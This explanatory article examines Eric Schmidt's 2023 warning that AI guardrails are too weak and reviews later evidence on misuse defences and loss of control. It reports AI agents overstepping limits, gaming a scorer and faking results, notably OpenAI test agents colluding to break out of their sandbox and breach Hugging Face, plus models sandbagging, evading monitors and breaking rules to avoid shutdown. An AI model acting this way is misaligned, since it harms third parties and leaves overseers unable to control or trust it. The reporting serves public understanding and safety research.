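# Eric Schmidt's warning about AI guardrails at the 2023 Axios AI+ Summit

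## What did Eric Schmidt say at the Axios summit in November 2023?

At the Axios AI+ Summit in Washington on 28 November 2023, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that the safeguards AI companies build into their products are not strong enough. He expected AI to become seriously dangerous in five to ten years, and he wanted an international panel of experts to keep governments accurately informed about it. Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news company Axios, interviewed him.

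No full transcript of the interview appears to be public, and Schmidt's remarks are known mainly from two reports. Axios (2023) ran a short one in its newsletter the next morning, and MeriTalk, a trade publication on technology in government, ran a longer one that quotes him extensively. The agenda from Axios (2023) scheduled him first, at 10:03, and the next guest at 10:30, so both reports condense a conversation of under half an hour.

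### The speaker and the moment

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011. He was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, until 2018 and its technical adviser until 2020, according to the Computer History Museum's *Eric E. Schmidt*. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. After that, in 2021, he launched the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that aims to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Bergengruen's *Eric Schmidt* (2024).

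Some coverage of the talk confused these dates. The Hill reported in *AI could endanger humanity in 5 years* (2023) that Schmidt left Google in 2011. Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years*, called him the commission's current chairman. But in March, in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2023), Schmidt had told a House subcommittee that he spoke for the Special Competitive Studies Project, and he referred to the commission as past work.

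The Axios summit took place about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public. On 30 October, President Biden had signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). According to a summary by The Conference Board, a business research group, the order required developers to share information about the safety of their models with the government and directed agencies to study the risks. At the start of November, the British government had hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries agreed to a joint declaration.

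That order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of other Biden orders, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). A further order (Federal Register, 2025) told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, had asked at the summit how the work under Biden's order would survive beyond his administration, as Axios (2023) reported in its policy newsletter that day.

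Schmidt also discussed OpenAI, whose board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in the month and taken him back within days, after most of the staff sided with him. Schmidt thought the outcome was inevitable once the staff had signed their open letter, and his lesson was "Don't fire Steve Jobs." He said founders of this kind are unusual and incredibly valuable. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told the summit that the same events showed how fragile everything was. She said there had to be rules because nobody could know who would be in charge of the technology at a given moment. Her conclusion is arguably more natural for someone who thinks companies' own safeguards are too weak, since a board that can remove the chief executive is one of those safeguards.

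### From weak guardrails to an expert panel

Schmidt made the argument to Allen's audience when asked whether global regulation was feasible. According to MeriTalk, he began by describing a year of meetings among people in the technology industry, including himself. He said the group had concluded that AI was moving beyond what governments and regulators understood, and completely agreed that some systems and scenarios are dangerous.

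Schmidt then turned to the companies' guardrails, the measures they build into an AI product to stop it causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. He said every developer of a big model had a group working on guardrails, and gave a mock-biblical example of the rules, "thou shalt not talk about killing". He singled out Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had trained its model on a "constitution", a written set of principles that it had hired people to help design.

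Schmidt's central claim about the guardrails was that "none of us believe that this is strong enough." He was reporting the private opinion of people who build and finance these systems, and he does not cite a test, an incident or a measured failure rate in either account of the talk. His remark is evidence that a well-placed insider and, by his account, his peers lacked confidence in the guardrails of 2023, but it does not show that the guardrails failed.

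Schmidt said that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki it took 18 years or so to reach a treaty on nuclear tests, and that with AI "we don't have that kind of time". So he said the best path for now was to build something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body founded in 1988 that assesses published climate research for governments. The AI body would give policymakers accurate information about what was going on.

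MeriTalk reports that Schmidt also favoured a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, though it doesn't quote him mentioning that agency. The atomic agency differs greatly from the climate panel because it sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, while the panel reviews the science and leaves governments to decide whether to act.

Schmidt's case for answering weak guardrails with an expert panel needs more support than he gave it, at least as reported. Informing ministers does not by itself make any product safer. His argument depends on his opening premise that governments do not understand the technology. If ignorance is what stops them writing good rules, they need information first. But a panel followed by rules could well take longer than rules alone, which fits poorly with his complaint about slow treaties. He seems to have been partly aware of this. Asked how likely such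 a body was, he pointed to the Bletchley declaration and Biden's order as a "first taste of winning", then said that all of it together was only a beginning and still not enough.

### "Fine for some years"

Schmidt did not think the AI products of 2023 were about to kill people on a large scale. He complained that people who don't understand the subject panic about it in the media, and said "we're going to be fine for some years". He thought so because AI had many smart people and a lot of money behind it, the consequences were serious, and people were paying attention.

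Schmidt said things would stop being fine when computers could "set their own objective function". An objective function is the measure of success that developers choose and then build or train an AI system to maximise. For a program that recommends videos, it might be the number of minutes people watch, and training would adjust the program to increase that number. Schmidt used the term loosely to mean a system's goals in general, and he was worried about a system that chooses its own goals.

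Schmidt described a heavily guarded supercomputer that one day finds access to weapons. He said nobody could be sure such a system would tell the truth about what it was doing, and suggested that developers should perhaps build one that does before giving it access to weapons. He called all of this theoretical and said that if an AI system did something bad in 2023, "a human made it do it".

That distinction partly explains how he could call the guardrails too weak and still expect a few good years. A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing killing has to withstand a person typing at it, but he seems to have thought the guardrails too weak to withstand a system pursuing its own aims. He also used "fine" in a narrow sense, since he expected the following year to be full of copyright disputes, misinformation and election interference all over the world. He was resigned to these problems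 because the technology was already out, and said "we can't really fix that one".

Schmidt was much more optimistic about what AI could do for people. He wanted an AI doctor to work with nurses and other medical staff around the world in their own languages, providing basic medical knowledge at first and eventually matching the standard in the United States. He also wanted every student to have an AI tutor that worked alongside the teacher. He challenged anyone to argue that either would do net harm. In the spring he had been less sure about the tutor. Fortune (2023) quoted him praising the idea and then wondering what happens when people fall in love with their AI tutors.

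### How five to ten years became five

The Hill's headline was that AI could endanger humanity in five years, and Futurism's was almost the same, but the text of both articles gives the range as five to ten years.

Some coverage dropped the upper end of Schmidt's estimate, and some changed what the estimate referred to. In MeriTalk's quotations, "five to ten" is the number of years until computers can set their own objectives, after which danger begins. Axios wrote that AI capabilities "could endanger humanity within five to 10 years", which is defensible as a summary but shifts the date from the ability to the catastrophe. The Hill, working from Axios, made the same change to an older estimate. Schmidt had said that the usual answer two years earlier was 20 years, but The Hill reported that experts had warned two years earlier that AI could endanger humanity in 20 years.

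Axios's newsletter and the two articles with the alarming headlines also omit Schmidt's remark about being fine for some years and his admission that the weapons scenario was theoretical. Anyone who read only those would have thought he was much more frightened of existing products than he was. Futurism also described the body he wanted as non-governmental, although he wanted one like the IPCC, whose members are governments.

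MeriTalk's report is therefore the better guide to what he meant, though it is also one journalist's selection. The two first-hand reports agree on the main points. In both, Schmidt says that the guardrails are inadequate, that the threshold is five to ten years away, and that some experts expect it in as little as two. He also proposes an expert panel as a first step.

### What the other speakers wanted

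Most of the summit was about more immediate problems. Klobuchar thought that if Congress did one thing soon, it should be to address elections. Reeve Givens agreed that the issue was urgent but, rather than wait for Congress, called on companies and election officials to act at once. She complained that social media platforms were making their biggest cuts to trust and safety work since 2016. Schmidt had told the same audience that election interference could not be fixed, at least for the coming year.

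Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, worried that a handful of firms and individuals could gain "enormous control over decisions made throughout the world". He thought existing laws could deal with much of the harm, and he was unenthusiastic about creating a new agency for AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, argued that people who distrust AI will not adopt it, and then nobody gets the benefits.

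### Did he change his mind about regulation?

MeriTalk reported that Schmidt said "we want regulation", which would have surprised anyone following him that year. He said it was the first time senior technology leaders who are engineers had asked for it.

In April, Schmidt had opposed the six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI that Elon Musk and others had called for in an open letter. He told the Australian Financial Review that a pause would "simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. He wanted everybody to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails. But he expected any government response to be clumsy, because so few officials understood the subject, and he favoured letting the industry "try to get its act together".

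He was blunter in May, on NBC's *Meet the Press*. Futurism quoted him as saying that he would much rather have the companies "define reasonable boundaries", and that no one in government could get it right. Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to…*, reported that he also wanted the main companies to agree to avoid a race to the bottom, and international agreement on which behaviours are worst. Ten days later, in London, Schmidt called AI an "existential risk" that could leave very many people harmed or killed, "not today, but reasonably soon", according to Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023). He did not expect the United States to create a new regulator. At another event, while the European Union's AI Act was still pending, he accused most governments of "screwing it up" and advised against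 regulating until there was a clearer target, according to The Record's *US needs an AI czar to help regulate risky technology*.

All year Schmidt held that the serious danger lay ahead, that officials did not understand the technology, and that the worst behaviours needed international agreement. Given those views, it was sensible to want a panel to educate policymakers. His statement that "we want regulation" did not commit him to much. He immediately added that the industry wanted it done in its own way, which he said never works in Washington, and the one institution he asked for would have no power to bind a company.

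Schmidt's view of the companies did change, though. In May he trusted them to draw the boundaries, but by November he was saying that none of his peers thought those boundaries were adequate. The simplest reading is that his confidence in self-regulation fell over the year while his doubts about government did not change. He could hold both views if he thought the companies were the least bad judges available and still not good enough, but he is not on record as saying so.

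### His money in AI

Schmidt had a financial stake in the industry he was describing. Anthropic (2021) listed him among the investors in a $124 million funding round, two and a half years before he praised the company's constitution on stage. Neither Axios nor MeriTalk reports him mentioning that investment. Inflection AI (2023), a chatbot developer, named him among the lead investors in its $1.3 billion round in June 2023. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, proposed the panel with him that October.

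These were two of Schmidt's many holdings. Venture funds that he owned or had a stake in had backed at least 57 AI startups, seven of which won government contracts or support, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of him, cites a CNBC count of more than 50 AI investments by Schmidt and entities connected to him while he led the national security commission. Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments* quotes CNBC as finding no indication that he had broken ethics rules. His interests have grown since the summit. Blum (2026) describes his latest venture, Bolt Data & Energy, which develops power and data-centre campuses in West Texas.

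As an investor in AI companies, Schmidt gains little from telling a Washington audience that the companies' safety measures are inadequate, which makes him, if anything, more believable on that point. But his preference for an advisory panel over binding rules and his argument in April that a pause would only help China both suit his financial interests. Those positions may still be right, but they need support from someone with less to gain.

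## Are AI companies' guardrails too weak, as he said?

AI companies' guardrails are too weak against people who deliberately misuse AI. They are stronger in 2026 than they were in 2023, but attackers still get past them, and in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of its most advanced new models until its filters improve. Nobody knows whether guardrails would contain an AI system that pursues its own goals. Some recent tests are encouraging, but the results are hard to trust because models now often detect that they are being tested.

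### How the guardrails work

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing, some of it about poisons, weapons and fraud. Without further training, it may answer a question about making poison as readily as a harmless one.

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training text before they train a model on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit, found that this works against some dangerous abilities. But sorting so much text is expensive and error-prone, and developers also rely heavily on further training after this initial stage.

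The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers and pick the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. If raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, refusals become more common. But this method rewards whatever raters like. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making those answers more accurate.

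Anthropic replaced some of the human ratings with a written list of principles, the "constitution" that Schmidt mentioned. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chooses which of two answers better fits the principles, and these choices replace human ratings about harm.

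Anyone can read such a list of principles, unlike the reasons behind thousands of individual ratings. But the principles only shape the training. The model does not look up each request in a rulebook, and training makes a refusal likely without guaranteeing it, so Schmidt's "thou shalt not" makes the arrangement sound firmer than it is.

Developers also attack their own models and train them to handle the attacks that worked. This fixes the weaknesses someone has found, and attackers then look for others.

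Filters are separate programs that scan what the user types and what the model produces. They don't depend on the model's training, so they can stop an answer that the model should have refused. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though the filters use extra computing power and some attacks get through. A strict filter will also block some people who have good reasons for asking, such as toxicologists.

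Before a model is released, company staff and outside testers measure what it can do and try to make it misbehave. The results help companies decide which safeguards the model needs. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, pointed out in its first report that companies largely design the tests of their own products, and that government experts mostly receive the results companies choose to share.

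Finally, a company can limit who uses a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

### One harmful request

Suppose a man with an ordinary account asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. His account gives him only the public version of the model. A filter scans his message and will probably block it. If it doesn't, the model's training should lead it to refuse. If the model starts to answer anyway, another filter scans the answer and can cut it off. The company may also keep a record of the exchange, notice that he keeps trying and close his account.

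Developers call this layering defence in depth. In a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio's team described it as a way to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails. If each of three layers missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were independent, only one request in a thousand would get through all three. But the misses are probably related, since a request that seems innocent enough to pass one layer may well pass the next. The true figure could be anywhere between one in a thousand and one in ten, so companies have to measure the whole system rather than multiply the layers' miss rates.

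### Who wrote Anthropic's constitution?

Schmidt's remark that Anthropic "hired a bunch of people" to design the constitution, as MeriTalk quotes it, does not match Anthropic's own account. Bai and colleagues picked the principles for their 2022 research in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group should eventually redo them. In *Claude's Constitution* (2023), Anthropic listed the sources its employees had selected for the version used in its product, which included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules from DeepMind, another AI laboratory.

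Schmidt may have been thinking of *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an experiment that Anthropic published six weeks before the summit. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The resulting constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own and put more weight on impartiality. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution and found that the model trained on the public's was less biased on a standard test and about equally capable.

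Anthropic used that public constitution in a research model. The Claude that customers were using in November 2023 relied on the constitution from Anthropic's staff, so Schmidt was wrong about the product, or at best had confused two projects. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument much, because consulting the public may make the principles fairer but doesn't make a model follow them more reliably.

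### Misuse and loss of control are different problems

Schmidt treated weak rules for chatbots as a reason to worry about computers that choose their own goals, but the two claims need separate evidence.

Misuse occurs when a person wants something harmful and the model helps. Loss of control occurs when humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop the system, perhaps because it is pursuing something its developers never intended. A perfectly obedient model would never resist its owner, but it would be very dangerous in the hands of a terrorist. Another model might refuse every terrorist and still copy files it had no permission to touch because they helped it finish a task. The rate of successful misuse therefore does not show whether a model has aims of its own.

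The guardrails also work differently in the two cases. A filter that looks for talk of nerve agents is little help when an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by using computers, logs in with a password it should not have used. Training helps against misuse because it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but if that training has also produced a goal that nobody intended, it can't protect against that goal.

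Some measures help against both malicious users and misbehaving agents. Monitoring can reveal either one, and keeping a model away from sensitive systems limits the damage. The two problems can also overlap, as when an outsider hijacks an agent that is working for somebody else.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also distinguishes misuse from loss of control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can examine the model's inner workings and whether it will hold the model back. When the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) launched its report, co-chair Yoshua Bengio likewise spoke of catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users".

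### Misuse: better defences, still beaten

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that developers still could not fully prevent AI systems from carrying out even well-known and overtly harmful requests. Their evidence includes a contest in which more than 60,000 attacks made a leading model break its own company's policies. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that the contest drew 1.8 million attempts, so roughly one in thirty worked. But an attacker can usually try again. If every attempt had an independent chance of one in thirty, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about half the time.

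Developers have also reported figures on prompt injection, in which text from an outsider, rather than from the user, directs what the AI does. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time but remained relatively high. Bengio and colleagues also noted that many leading models now resist most of the older published attacks. The guardrails have clearly improved since Schmidt spoke, but progress has been slow against the most skilled attackers, who matter most if the harm is a biological weapon.

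The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached a similar verdict in July. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel judged that companies that keep their models private are the most able to prevent misuse, but that even their ability is "currently insufficient". It made that judgement in a table comparing types of model and gave no overall failure rate. The report does give a figure for popular AI coding agents. In the worst case, 84% of attempts to trick them into running malicious commands succeeded, though that covers only one kind of product.

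Guardrails are far weaker on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company that made the model can't filter requests, see what people do with it or take it back, and users can remove the safety training. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best private ones. Even perfect guardrails at Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore only delay the release of similar abilities without them.

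Anthropic, the company Schmidt used as his example, has provided the strongest recent support for his view. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This is more convincing evidence than an investor's report of what his peers think, because Anthropic is giving up sales over the weakness of its own filters. The pause applies only to new models, so it is not an admission that every existing product is unsafe. The pause is also itself a guardrail, and it depends entirely on Anthropic's willingness to keep it.

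Amodei also revealed in the essay that training of Anthropic's next model had been delayed, which Lotz (2026) treated as the main news in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said the delay was to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), which better misuse filters would not have addressed.

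### Goals of its own: good results that are hard to trust

An AI system can end up with the wrong goal even if it never rewrites its objective function, as Schmidt imagined it might. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. Although the agent had played the training levels perfectly, it had learned a different goal from the one they intended, and they could not have detected this from its training scores.

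In February, Bengio and colleagues thought current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, partly because agents failed at long tasks. Their evidence ended in December 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. By July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had reported growing evidence of agents violating their instructions, and laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety rules to avoid being shut down. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents would obey.

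The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject in September, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) left open whether today's safeguards would still hold against agents able to understand them and look for ways past them. Although the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

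There is good evidence against Schmidt's view that guardrails are too weak. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent from reaching anything outside it, and counted how often they used outside credentials or files. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5, another recent model, in 3.3%. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

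The twelvefold drop is a large improvement and is evidence that developers can reduce violations. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the remaining 3.1% isn't the rate to expect in everyday work. But companies run very large numbers of agents, and at that rate a thousand comparable tasks would produce about 31 violations.

Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* describes separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (2026), in which a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

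The 3.1% sandbox result has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trained the model to stay within its limits, or the model may do so mainly when it detects a test. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave the same way without that suspicion, and the 96% and the sandbox figure come from different tests. Still, Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

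Training the suspicion away might not help. Bengio and colleagues found that penalising a model for evading oversight can teach it to produce outputs that the monitor fails to catch. To get around this, researchers are examining models' internal computations, which may show signs of deception even when the answers look fine. These methods are not yet reliable, and outsiders can apply them to a private model only if its developer gives them access.

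## When did he expect AI to become dangerous, and how has that forecast fared?

Schmidt expected AI to become dangerous once computers could set their own goals. In November 2023 he thought that was five to ten years away, between late 2028 and late 2033. It is too early to say whether he was right, but there are signs that his forecast was too late. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems without being told to, and one prominent group of forecasters now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027. But Schmidt never said what would count as a computer setting its own goals, and on a strict reading there is still no good evidence that one has.

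### Turning his estimates into dates

MeriTalk quotes three estimates from Schmidt. He said that in 2021 the usual answer was 20 years, or 2041, and that it had always been 20 years. His own estimate was five to ten years, or November 2028 to November 2033, which is 8 to 13 years earlier than 2041. He said some people believed it was "two, three, four years", or late 2025 to late 2027.

December 2026 is within the range those people gave but almost two years before Schmidt's own range begins. If computers cross his threshold in 2027, the people he quoted will have been right, and his own estimate will have been too late.

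### The supercomputer that finds weapons

Schmidt had used the term "objective function" in an earlier interview with Ian Bremmer, recorded in GZERO Media's *TRANSCRIPT*. He worried about social media's revenue and engagement goals and said nobody knew how to regulate its objective functions. Companies choose those goals and the software pursues them, but at the Axios summit he was worried about software that also chooses the goals.

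Axios also quotes him as saying that the danger arrives when a computer can "start to make its own decisions to do things", which is a much lower threshold. A self-driving car meets it by deciding when to change lanes, even though the passenger still chooses the destination.

It is unclear which he meant from his example of the guarded supercomputer that finds access to weapons. Schmidt did not say why the machine would seek weapons or whether it would use them. A computer working on an ordinary assigned task could come across the same access and conceal it, so the example depends more on security and honesty than on where the goal came from.

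His remedy, making the system truthful before giving it access to weapons, also fits the story badly, because in the story nobody gives it access. The system would have to be truthful before it could find things its guards had missed.

### What would count as crossing the line?

On the weakest reading, a computer sets its own objective when it pursues something nobody intended while doing a task people gave it. A log showing that its actions departed from its instructions would be evidence of this. AI systems were doing this long before the summit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing agent from about a decade earlier that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. Schmidt almost certainly did not mean this, since he thought the threshold was still years away.

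A stricter reading requires a lasting goal that the system carries from task to task and pursues even when this undermines what it was asked to do. One strange log would not be enough evidence; researchers would want to see the same aim in unrelated tasks, or an aim that survives attempts to train it away. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026) summarises a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and reports that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in models in use. The summary is machine-made, so it is weak evidence. It also reports that 25 of 44 incidents combined deception with agents exceeding their authority.

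Schmidt later talked mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. Evidence for this would be an AI system that repeatedly finds better ways to train its successors without human help. A perfectly obedient system could do this on request, without a goal of its own.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 problems, an agent has to break into a piece of flawed software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said in its first account that it had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment with no internet access.

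Some of the problems may have been impossible. The problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems the agents later discussed with each other came from that group.

On 8 July a stuck agent found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting, and they had worked out how to get the hidden answers without solving the problems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found when they examined the agents' records.

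The agents carried on because they had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat. Some ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the scorer worked and then fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had got its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

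One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Others refused to take part, and one described the break-in as "clearly unethical".

In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase an earlier message board, and the tests resumed.

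Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. The agents broke in on 11 July and Hugging Face shut them out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, but that it did not know whose system it was. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the material because they could not tell a victim from an attacker. It used an open-weight model instead.

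OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, the same day agents gained full control of one of its research clusters. On 20 July, nine days after the Hugging Face break-in, the company linked the agents to that attack.

The known damage was limited. The agents obtained some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. They also got into four accounts on other services and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

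The outside investigators saw only part of this. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave them six days at its offices and let them investigate only the attack on Hugging Face. They could not use the internal research model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI had failed to keep about a tenth of the logs.

### Did the agents have goals of their own?

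Much of Schmidt's supercomputer story happened in July, though no weapons were involved. The agents got past their safeguards, found access that nobody had given them, and tried to hide what they had done. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood studied contained faked results, though the ones they saw came from tests that were easy to spot. Greenblatt reported that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and that they mainly targeted the scorer.

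In 2023 Schmidt said that if an AI system did something bad, a human had made it do so. People set the test in July, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* pointed out that no human directed the individual steps.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published that brief on 21 September. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said researchers had long identified three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own", knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. But it gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

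Others think this makes the agents sound too independent. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the system had done what it was asked, and that "its way out of it was to cheat". Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel was treating corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery. In their view, the main failure was in oversight at OpenAI.

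OpenAI's own findings support them on security. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning on these tests. The company said the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Poor security let the agents get out, and their training partly explains why they tried. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files and test code became more common, and the training then rewarded them. So the agents probably already had a habit of cheating when the test began, a fair example of training producing an aim that nobody wanted.

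It is weaker evidence for a lasting goal. The agents were mostly still trying to pass the test they had been given. A lasting goal should also be hard to switch off, but OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

The best evidence on the other side is that some agents stopped working on their own problems and gathered access and credentials for the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm". This looks like a new objective, but the agents picked it up from one another during a single episode, and nobody has shown that it would persist in other work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took a middle position in Scientific American. He was willing to call the agents rogue because they had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended,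 but he did not mean that they had developed malicious goals.

### What forecasters expect now

Forecasters have been more willing than the UN panel to give dates, though mostly for when AI will gain certain abilities rather than when it will choose its own goals. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that its authors all thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal.

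Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that the authors' individual dates for AI that beats top human experts now range from September 2027 to September 2028. The dates moved mainly because METR had found that AI was roughly doubling Anthropic's pace of research. Most of the evidence still comes from the AI companies, so it is hard for outsiders to check.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects this to take much longer. Patel (2026) interviewed him alongside Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would become more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

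Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development without more computing power. If better AI finds much more efficient ways to use the chips that companies already have, those gains could produce still better AI, and a decade of progress might take months. Kokotajlo thinks this will probably happen, while Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident that the gains would compound that far.

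METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because AI can double a laboratory's pace by helping its researchers and still be poor at replacing them. The AI Futures Project expects AI to become good at replacing them soon.

If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, AI will pass the best human experts before Schmidt's range begins. His estimate was too early if Erdil's median of 2040 is right, because that is seven years after Schmidt's range ends and close to 2041, the date Schmidt said people had abandoned.

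Some people do forecast loss of control itself. Kokotajlo told Patel that misaligned AI systems would probably be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Paul Christiano, who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, according to Way Into AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

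### Schmidt's later dates, and when to unplug

Schmidt has kept making predictions since the summit. In May 2024 he discussed when to "pull the plug" in an interview for Noema's *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*. Remarks that appear to come from that interview resurfaced in September 2026 as if they were new. In Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), Schmidt predicts that AI agents will work together and eventually develop a language people cannot understand, and says people should then switch them off.

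That would be a poor warning sign on its own. It would not have appeared in July, when, as Kahn noted, hundreds of agents at OpenAI cooperated in ordinary human language.

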